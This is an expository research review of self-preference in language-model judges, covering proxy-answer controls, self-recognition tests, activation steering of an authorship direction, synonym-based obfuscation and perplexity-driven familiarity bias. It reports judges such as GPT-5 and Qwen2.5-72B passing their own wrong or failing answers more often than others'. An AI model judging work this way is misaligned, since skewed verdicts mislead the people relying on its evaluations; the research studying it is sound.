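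Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, using 16 models, most of them from 2024 or before. They took maths problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and programming tasks from Chen, Wei and colleagues. The study by Chen, Wang and colleagues provided general instructions, questions that test truthfulness, and translations from German. They also used the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues and a reading-comprehension test that Mahbub and Feng had used in 2025. Roytburg and colleagues report that, across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control, and 51% of the original findings remain statistically significant.

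Three of their results show how differently the control can turn out.

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for proxy answers | Difference (points) | Questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 | 0.98 |

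Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers to the same questions 42.7% of the time, a gap of 19.3 points. The original results table has no column for the 42.7% proxy rate, which can be calculated from the other two figures. It labels the gap an "updated" version of the first rate, so Qwen's self-preference seems to drop from 62.0% to 19.3%. Qwen would probably have cast most of its mistaken votes whoever wrote the answers, but it also clearly favored its own. The margin was positive against all seven rival models, from 9.5 to 33.6 points, although 50 questions is a small sample.

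Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong maths answers about a third of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. The rate for its own wrong answers was the lower of the two against six of the seven rivals. This judge fits the objection well because it is bad at judging maths that it cannot do but does not favour its own text.

GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. Summaries have no answer key, so the newer model GPT-5.2 supplied the gold judgments. A summary counts as "wrong" if GPT-5.2 preferred the rival's. The proxies came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released more than a year after GPT-4. A summary by one of these models can lose to the rival's and still be better than GPT-4's. The −22.8-point difference may therefore reflect better proxy summaries, so it does not show that GPT-4 undervalues its own writing.

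### Where a preference remains

The following table averages the results for each task, giving every judge equal weight. The news summaries have four results because two judges each worked on two datasets.

| Task | Votes for own wrong answer | Average difference from proxies (points) | Results significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 35.0% | +11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| MMLU | 49.1% | +6.9 | 7 of 11 |
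| Translation | 32.2% | +4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Programming | 32.7% | +4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| Maths | 39.4% | +2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

On general instructions, the difference was positive for five of eight judges, and the three exceptions were the smallest Qwen models. Gemma 2 9B had the largest preference there, at 21.9 or 32.5 points depending on the rival.

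On MMLU, too, larger judges kept more of their apparent self-preference. The difference grew with every step in size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter version to 19.3 for the 72-billion one. It was −12.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B and +23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The control can also change which judge looks worst. On programming, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers at one of the lowest rates (25.8%) but had the largest difference from the proxies (10.3 points).

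The overall figure of 10.4% doesn't show this variation. In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that the confound they found "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%", while in the introduction they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The number appears to be the average of the percentage reductions in their results table, which is almost exactly 89.6% without the news summaries and about 93.5% with them. A result that drops below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so it can offset a result in which much of the preference remains. On MMLU the reductions average 93%, but seven of the eleven judges still show a significant preference, including Qwen2.5-72B, which keeps 31% of its original figure.

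A percentage reduction is also a strange measure here, because an impartial judge's original score would not be zero. If a judge with no self-preference guesses, voting for each wrong answer half the time, the control lowers its score from 50% to 0, a reduction of 100%.

Several other summary figures disagree with the detailed results. The introduction says 44% of experiments showed no bias or negative bias, but only 21 of the 54 results in the table (39%) are at or below zero. For maths, the text counts five of eleven judges with no bias or negative bias, while the table shows seven. The text also says Llama 3.1 8B falls from 49% to 3.2% on general instructions, but the table shows a fall from 39.1% to 6.8%. These discrepancies don't reverse the main finding, but it is safer to rely on the detailed results.

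Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first. Roytburg and colleagues also tested this, with five judges, and describe the benefit as inconsistent, with self-preference rising on MMLU. The raw votes did rise for four of the five judges on MMLU, but the difference from the proxies fell for all five, from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference also fell for four of the five judges on programming, but on maths it rose for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from −2.8 to +18.4. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more cases (785 against 70 for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU). It is still unclear whether reasoning reduces a judge's favour for its own text, as opposed to its mistakes in general.

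### Are the proxies fair substitutes?

If uncertainty explains the votes, it should be visible in the vote probabilities. Roytburg and colleagues measured uncertainty with binary entropy, which is 1 bit when a judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and approaches 0 as the judge becomes certain. Across experiments, a judge's entropy on its own wrong answers correlated at 0.85 with its entropy on the proxies, which they take as a sign that self-preference does not drive the votes. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favors. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers with a probability of 0.8 and for the proxies with a probability of 0.2 strongly prefers its own text, yet its entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases. The correlation can therefore be high even if judges treat the two kinds of answer very differently.

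A more serious difficulty is that two wrong answers may not be equally bad. Models that are better at programming tend to make subtler mistakes. Across the twelve models studied by Pombal and colleagues, judges tended to be less accurate on the programs containing a model's failures when that model passed a larger share of tests (rank correlation −0.71). If the same holds for maths and multiple-choice questions, a strong judge's wrong answers will be more convincing than those of weaker proxies, and an impartial judge would vote for them more often. A weak judge's wrong answers would tend to be less convincing than those of its proxies. This could produce the pattern on MMLU, where the differences are negative for small judges and large and positive for big ones.

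Roytburg and colleagues checked for such a mismatch by using only proxies from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over maths, MMLU and programming, the difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only the difference for Qwen2.5-72B was still more than twice its standard error. They describe this as consistent with their main analysis, but it also weakens the case for self-preference in the larger judges. However, the averages do not match the main results well. Gemma 2 27B averages −6.8 points with all proxies, although its difference was positive on each of the three tasks in the main table.

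In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models judge story ideas blind. They likewise found no self-preference after adjusting for quality and severity and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied.

Another check used only proxies with the same wrong final answer as the judge. On a multiple-choice question, the two responses then choose the same letter and differ only in their explanations. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, all more than three standard errors above zero. Agreement with the wrong final answer cannot fully account for these preferences, because the proxy gives the same answer. The judges' own explanations might be more persuasive, or more familiar to them.

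Familiarity also complicates the control. Language models wrote the proxies too, so a judge may find them easy to predict. If it favours familiar text, it will favour familiar proxies, and subtracting their votes will remove this effect along with the effect of hard questions. Suppose that, without familiarity or recognition, a judge would vote for any wrong answer to certain questions 30% of the time. Familiarity adds 15 points for its own answers and 10 for the proxies, and recognising its own text adds another 5. The judge then votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for the proxies 40% of the time. The control leaves 10 points, 5 from recognition and 5 from the extra familiarity of the judge's own text. It removes the 10 points of familiarity that both kinds of answer share, although they are as much a bias as the rest.

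If the proxies were exactly as familiar to the judge as its own answers, the control would remove the familiarity effect completely and isolate what is specific to the judge's own text. How familiar a proxy is depends on which model wrote it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how predictable answers were to judges from four open model families, leaving out each judge's own text. Text from other models in the judge's family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), and text from other families −1.38 (about 4). Proxies from the judge's own family are therefore likely to be closer substitutes than proxies from other families. Roytburg and colleagues allowed both, and found that excluding proxies from the judge's family made little difference to their results.

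Perplexity measurements by Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge's own text is usually more familiar to it than the average proxy. They ranked the text of all twelve authors by its perplexity for each of nine open judges, and the judge's own text rarely fell in the upper half. Some of the effect of familiarity therefore probably remains after the subtraction. A small difference from the proxies is evidence against a bias towards the judge's own text in particular, but it is little evidence for or against a bias towards familiar text in general.

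### Tests that two models both failed

Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-5, a stronger and more recent judge than any that Roytburg's team tested for self-preference. They took programming tests from LiveCodeBench that GPT-5's program and another capable model's program had both failed, and GPT-5 judged whether each program would pass. Both programs faced the same test, so any difficulty in assessing that test applied to both judgments. They did the same with criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench that, according to a panel of judges, both models' answers had failed. The ratios below are the rate at which GPT-5 passed its own failures divided by the rate at which it passed the other model's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

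| Other model | Programming tests | Ratio | Medical criteria | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 221 | 7.1 (3.9–23.5) | 7,479 | 1.30 (1.18–1.46) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 5.5 (3.1–12.8) | 8,794 | 1.46 (1.32–1.62) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 247 | 12.3 (6.5–39.0) | 8,335 | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

All six intervals lie above 1. The programming ratios are imprecise because the samples are small and GPT-5 seldom passed the other models' failures, but even the lowest bound is about 3. Restricting the comparison to shared failures did not consistently shrink the effect. The programming ratio fell from 19.1 to 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B but rose from 5.5 to 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B.

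These results can be compared with the proxy-answer control. If a judge accepts its own failures r times as often as another model's, then a share of 1 − 1/r of its mistakes about its own text exceeds what the control accounts for. For GPT-5, this share is between 82% and 92% on programming and between 23% and 32% on the medical criteria. The medical range is close to the 31% for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU. The estimate that about a tenth of self-preference survives a control comes mainly from older and often much smaller models, and it does not hold for every judge and task, as GPT-5's verdicts on code show.

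Difficulty may still explain part of that exception. When two programs fail the same test, one may have a subtler bug than the other. GPT-5 was the best programmer of the twelve models, so its bugs were probably subtler on average than those of the models in the table. The committee of five judges also passed GPT-5's failures unusually often, which supports this explanation.

A shared failure also doesn't show why GPT-5 accepted its own program. GPT-5 might have recognised its own code or found it easy to predict. It might also have misread the task in the same way when writing the program and when judging it. Its own program would then look correct, but it could still catch an unrelated bug that made another model's program fail the same test.

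## Self-recognition: do judges favour text because they know it is theirs?

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from other authors' text when the prompt names no author. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng point out that a model could meet this purely behavioural definition without any concept of itself, and could prefer its own text without recognising it. They hypothesised that recognition helps to cause the preference. If so, GPT-5 may approve its own faulty programs because signs in the code identify it as GPT-5's, and hiding those signs should make GPT-5 a fairer judge.

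### Recognising a text and claiming it

The simplest test is to show a model one text and ask whether it wrote it. A high rate of "yes" for the model's own text doesn't by itself show that the model recognises it, because the model may answer "yes" for every text. Panickssery and colleagues ran this test on summaries of news articles and recorded the average probability that each model gave to "yes".

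| Model asked | Llama 2's summaries | GPT-3.5's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | People's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.726 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.195 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

GPT-3.5 identified its own summaries as its own with a probability of 0.878, but the probability was slightly higher for GPT-4's summaries. Llama 2 was about equally likely to identify summaries from any of the four sources as its own. GPT-4 rarely identified any summary as its own, including those it had written, and was most likely to do so for Llama 2's.

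Recognition therefore has to show in the difference between two rates. Suppose a model claims a share c<sub>own</sub> of its own texts and a share c<sub>other</sub> of other authors' texts, and the test contains equally many of each. Its accuracy is then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c_{\text{own}} + (1 - c_{\text{other}})}{2}$$

If half the texts are the model's own, a model that gives the same answer for every text scores 50%. Accuracy can mislead when other authors' texts outnumber the model's own. For example, if the model is one of ten authors who supply equal numbers of texts, it can score 90% by always answering "no" when asked whether it wrote a text.

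Showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote avoids this problem, because the model has to pick exactly one. But it brings back position bias.

### The summary experiments of 2024

Panickssery and colleagues used the pairwise test for their main experiments on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date. The models summarised 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSum, which uses single-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which uses three or four short highlights. Each model then read an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. The researchers asked it, in separate prompts, which summary it had written and which it preferred. The scores are the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 is chance.

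GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Its average preference for them was 0.71 on XSum and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The other two models stayed close to chance in both recognising and preferring their own summaries. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, so it was mostly choosing by position.

To check whether this preference was deserved, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 people to compare pairs of the models' summaries, 900 pairs in total. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. The researchers concluded that the gaps in quality were too small to justify the models' preferences, especially GPT-4's.

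They then tested whether changing a model's ability to recognise its own text changed its preference for that text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to identify which summary they had written. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

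| Extra training | Recognition, XSum | Preference, XSum | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Own text, XSum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own text, CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer text, CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| More readable, CNN/DailyMail | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

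Training on authorship raised recognition and preference scores almost equally, even on the collection the model had not trained on. Across all the trained models, preference rose linearly with recognition. The researchers report that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy after training, which is hard to reconcile with Llama 2's average recognition scores of between 0.45 and 0.79.

### From correlation to cause

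The causal argument from these results rests on several premises, none of them secure. One is that the models favour their own summaries more than quality warrants. GPT-4's average scores include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the annotators did not judge, so they are not exactly comparable with the human win rates. Panickssery and colleagues also observe that two models' preferences for their own text over each other's add up to more than 1, so both models must favour themselves on some of the same pairs, where they cannot both be right. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of individual summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues later applied their proxy control to GPT-4's summaries, the preference reversed, though this may be because the proxy summaries were better.

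The argument also requires that recognition drives preference, not the reverse. A model might identify the better summary and assume that it wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether training had made the models write better summaries. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training, and those written after it scored 0.46. This rules out better writing as a side effect of the training, but a model might still answer the question about authorship by judging quality.

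The control training was meant to rule out other side effects. Its results followed the same trend as the rest, which the researchers took as support for a real link between recognition and preference. But the results for the "longer text" control suggest a simpler explanation. After that training, GPT-3.5 picked the other author's summary more than 80% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, whether the question was about authorship or preference. The training had taught it nothing about authorship, so it was most likely choosing the longer summary in reply to both questions, which are worded almost alike and both call for "1" or "2". If training on length can affect the answers to two unrelated questions, training on authorship can affect the answers to the question about preference. The two scores would then rise together even if recognition played no part in an ordinary judge's verdicts.

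Llama 2's answers before training support the same conclusion. It recognised its own summaries no better than chance, yet its confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its confidence that the summary was better (Kendall's tau of 0.73 on XSum, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank). The correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.41. A model can evidently give matching answers to the two questions without being able to recognise its own text.

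The researchers also labelled each summary with its author's name and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSum, GPT-4's preference score for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured whichever summary carried its name. On CNN/DailyMail, it preferred its own summary in both cases, with scores of 0.94 and 0.89. GPT-3.5 showed a smaller reversal on XSum, and Llama 2 showed none. The XSum result shows that a name can sway a judge, but names cannot account for a preference between unlabelled texts.

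Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence "initial" and say that the correlation does not prove causation. They also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The first is that models that are better at recognising their own text prefer it more strongly. The second is that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary as its own. Their controls do not support the second version, the one that matters for explaining a judge's mistakes. They suggest testing it by rewording a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it.

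### Choosing the best answer instead of one's own

Other researchers doubted that models recognise their own text at all. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that services use to verify a customer's identity. They told ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would let them tell their own reply from another model's. One of Claude's questions asked for three words that come to mind on hearing "ocean", with reasons. All ten models answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or developer, then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick its own.

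To compare choices between two answers with choices among five, the researchers assumed that a model gives each answer a score and picks the highest. Scores for other authors' answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the model's own answer have the same spread but average X. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is 1, it picks its own answer 76% of the time from two and 49% of the time from five, so these two percentages reflect the same ability.

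When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's in about 88% of cases, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's in only about 30%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 did distinguish the two answers but usually chose the wrong one. Across the whole group, weaker models tended to choose stronger models' answers, and stronger models tended to choose their own. The resulting order resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4. The results were much the same when the researchers asked which answer the model preferred.

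Davidson and colleagues infer that the models were picking the answer they rated best. They conjecture that training on human preferences may be responsible, because it teaches a model to produce whatever people rate most highly, so the model comes to equate its own answer with the best one. They had no independent measure of the answers' quality. If their explanation is right, it could account for much of the correlation found in the summary experiments before any extra training. A model that picks the better summary when asked which one it wrote will pick the same summary when asked which it prefers. If the model is also the best writer in the test, as GPT-4 was, it will seem to recognise its own text.

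Some models did have recognisable habits. Llama 3 70B tended to open with a compliment or enthusiasm, and Claude 3 Opus with a mild disclaimer about being an AI. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude picked its own answer 82% of the time when that answer began with such a preamble, and 62% when it began with neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 80% and 67%. Both models therefore did better than chance even without preambles. Davidson and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Panickssery's team because summaries are short and uniform, or because the model versions differed.

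A test of newer models found even less recognition. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read every text and tried to pick its author from a list of the ten. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

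Their guesses were not random, however. On the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. Where their written reasoning was available, the models often described the GPT and Claude families as top-tier and credited them with good writing, which again suggests that they relied on judgments of quality instead of recognition.

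Naming the author is harder than self-preference requires, because the model has to identify its own name as well as its style. A judge could favour text in its own style without being able to name itself. All the models except GLM-4.5 could identify their own family when asked who they were, but that was not always enough to pick the right name from a list. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake because it had no record of such a model being released. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship. Their results are strong evidence against judges identifying themselves by name, but weaker evidence against judges responding to some mark of their own writing.

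### Pairs, single texts and length

The same ten models also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had written each text. They averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, both below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok denied writing almost all the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that mostly answered "yes" on the long texts, and its accuracy there was the lowest at 11.4%, close to the 10% it would have scored by claiming every text. Longer texts did not help the models recognise their own writing, and made some of them more willing to claim texts they had not written.

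Models generally recognise their own text better when they can compare it with another text. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked why single texts are so much harder. Three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek series, averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy on single texts. The researchers examined the models' internal activity, the numbers that a network computes as it reads. Activity for a model's own text differed in structure from activity for other text, but the model's answers did not reflect this difference. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88% when the researchers used a procedure that compared the activity with stored patterns and altered it to produce the matching answer.

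The procedure itself identifies the author, so it shows that the model contains information about authorship but not that the model uses it. That information may also be about style rather than the self, because a network that processes style will respond differently to authors who write differently.

A model can also seem to recognise its own text when it is using length as a cue. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small Meta model, could tell its own text from text by people and most other models. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery who led the summary experiments.) The model's texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using that difference to identify them. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost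 most or all of its ability to tell its own text from other chat models' text, but it could still tell its own text from human writing.

This distinction matters for judging because a judge comparing a model's answer with a person's may well have usable signs of authorship, but in a benchmark that ranks chat models against one another, those signs may be little more than length or a stock opening phrase.

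### What happens inside the model

To find out where the remaining ability came from, Ackerman and Panickssery compared the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B. Meta had trained the base version to continue text but not to act as an assistant. When shown one trimmed text at a time, the chat model told its own writing from human writing in three of four collections, with accuracies of 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8%. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four. The researchers conclude that the chat model probably became familiar with its own text during later training, when it practised producing it.

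In the collection where the models continued a given text, the chat model's own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs. Choosing the more familiar text would therefore have identified the model's own almost every time, but Llama did not do this. The correlation between relative perplexity and its choices was −0.04 in that collection and did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison. Most of the correlations had the wrong sign, meaning that the model was slightly more likely to claim the less predictable text.

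They then looked for an internal sign of authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly identified its own text and classified the human one as not its own, then subtracted its average activity for the human texts from its average activity for its own. This gave a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding a multiple of this direction at a middle layer of the network made the model identify every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model identify none as its own. Removing the direction altogether reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it only while the model was reading one text of a pair could change which of the two the model identified as its own.

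The direction therefore helps to produce claims of authorship, and it had little effect on an unrelated task such as recognising a person's name. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and unpleasant or highly technical texts activated it least. It seems to track whether a text sounds like a well-trained assistant, which would explain why the model confuses itself with other assistants. The experiments tested only claims of authorship, so they do not show whether the direction also raises the marks a judge gives.

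*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) studied the same question in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. When shown one-sentence news summaries, the model claimed its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and human ones with a probability near zero. It claimed summaries by the base version of Llama about as readily as its own. It did not claim famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence. The model has memorised these and can predict them almost perfectly, so predictability alone is not enough to make it claim a text.

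G. then had the model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and afterwards judge them in its normal role as an assistant. It claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same network had written both. The model thus treats text in the assistant's voice as its own, rather than all text that its network produced.

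The claims followed a comparison between two readings of the same summary. G. measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, once while the model was acting as the assistant and once while it was acting as the character p who had written the summary:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

The assistant claimed the text less often when this gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. Unlike perplexity, entropy measures how uncertain the model was regardless of which token came next. The gap also depends on a second reader, whereas a text's perplexity for one model does not. These differences may help explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found such a weak link with perplexity.

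For unusual characters such as the pirate, it worked best to measure instead how much less uncertain the model was as that character than as the assistant. G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses about who wrote the text, the character and, as the standard alternative, the assistant. By that logic, a famous passage is no evidence that any particular reader wrote it, because every reader can predict it easily. But G. found no standard alternative for the assistant itself, and the base model did not work as one. The evidence is mainly correlational and comes from one model and about 30 summaries per author, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

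A model may also recognise its output without relying on style. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.1 disowned a word that the experimenter had placed in its reply, but accepted the word as its own if the experimenter had first inserted the matching concept into the model's internal activity. A judge given one of its old answers in a new prompt has no such earlier activity to draw on.

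### Disguising the judge's own answer

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) carried out the rewording test that Panickssery's team, which included Feng, had proposed. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, chose one of four answers to a question and gave a reason. Judges then compared pairs of answers in which only one was correct, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. When their own answer was the wrong one, judges that identified it as theirs were also more likely to vote for it (a correlation of 0.63).

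Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five main judges then less often identified their own answers and less often voted for their own wrong answers. The researchers repeated this with four more judges. The table shows how often the verdict was correct when the judge's own answer was wrong, and how well the judge recognised its own answers in general.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, synonyms | Recognition, original | Recognition, synonyms |
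|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Both measures moved in the predicted direction for every judge, but recognition cannot easily explain the size of the changes. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, well below what guessing would give, yet it voted for its own wrong answers 73% of the time. It also gained the most from the synonyms, although its recognition fell by barely a point.

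A test with programs shows the same mismatch. A third model rewrote the judge's faulty code in a different style without changing what it did. After this change, Llama 3.3 70B's correct verdicts against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, even though its recognition of its own code barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages appear to rest on only about 22 programs.

The synonyms probably did not shift the judges' votes by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng had the same judges compare original and altered answers by other models, and the votes shifted much less than when the altered answer was the judge's own. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons and found no difference in quality.

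Familiarity is a better candidate explanation. The researchers took their method from programs that detect machine-written text, some of which make small changes to a text and measure how much its perplexity rises. The rise tends to be largest for the model that wrote the text. Replacing two words can therefore make an answer less predictable to the model that wrote it, as well as harder for that model to recognise, with little effect on other judges. The experiment cannot show which of these changes affects the votes.

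Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges then identified their own answers more often than before, and voted for their own wrong answers more often too. If style were the source of the preference, they should have found it hard to tell the answers apart and favoured neither.

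The researchers attribute this increase to the judge agreeing with what its own answer claims. With the style equalised, the answers differ mainly in their claims, and the judge picks the one whose claim it would make itself, both when asked which is correct and when asked which it wrote. The human annotators had checked only the synonym changes, so part of the increase may have come from paraphrases that weakened the rival answer's argument.

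To test whether judges favour their own style or the answer they agree with, the researchers swapped the explanations. They showed each judge its own wrong answer with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) moved towards the correct answer, following the explanation they had written even though it supported an answer they had not chosen. The two smaller judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, became less accurate.

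For the stronger judges, then, the wording of an explanation can matter more than whether they agree with its conclusion, though they may simply have been better than the rival at arguing for the correct choice. When the wording no longer differs, a judge still favours its own mistake because it agrees with it. Mahbub and Feng doubt that any disguise could remove this part of the preference, because the judge would have to stop basing its verdict on what it takes to be correct.

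## Familiarity: do judges favour text they find easy to predict?

When Mahbub and Feng had two words in a judge's own wrong answer replaced with synonyms, the judge voted for that answer less often. The change probably also made the answer less predictable to the judge. The familiarity hypothesis is that a judge favours text it finds predictable (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. Under this hypothesis, a judge favours its own text only because that text usually has low perplexity for it, and it doesn't need to recognise the text as its own.

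A simple model of a verdict helps to keep the explanations apart. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another author's:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing its own} = q + f\,(\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{other}} - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{own}}) + s$$

Here q is the difference in quality, f is the weight the judge gives to familiarity, and s is any extra credit it gives its own text. Under the strict familiarity hypothesis, f is positive and s is zero. If recognition alone were responsible, s would be positive and f would be zero. Both could also be positive. With an f of 0.5, a judge whose own answer had half the perplexity of an equally good rival would choose its own about 59% of the time.

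A positive f may not be a bias, because clear prose tends to be predictable and people may like it too. Most studies of familiarity therefore test whether predictability affects judges more than it affects people.

### Early evidence from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The first tests used judges that are now long out of date. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 mark 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. Experts had already rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The collection dates from 2021, so GPT-4 had written none of them. The researchers grouped the summaries by the mark they received and calculated each group's average perplexity. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities, so the researchers used those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

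| Mark | Coherence, GPT-4's marks | Coherence, experts' marks | Relevance, GPT-4's marks | Relevance, experts' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 5.51 | 6.26 |

Experts also gave higher marks to more predictable summaries, but the differences were much smaller. GPT-4 also tended to give higher marks to summaries of articles with lower perplexity. Articles whose summaries it marked 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it marked 5. The corresponding averages for the experts' marks were 7.67 and 7.63. A summary should not get credit for its article being predictable, although a predictable article may lead to a predictable summary.

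Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the judge's error on each text directly. They call the tendency to overrate probable text and underrate improbable text "likelihood bias". For each text t, they took the log-probability of the text given the task and the difference between the judge's score and the human score, after putting both scores on the same scale. The bias is the rank correlation between the two quantities across all texts:

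$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\big(\log P(t),\; \text{judge's score}(t) - \text{human score}(t)\big)$$

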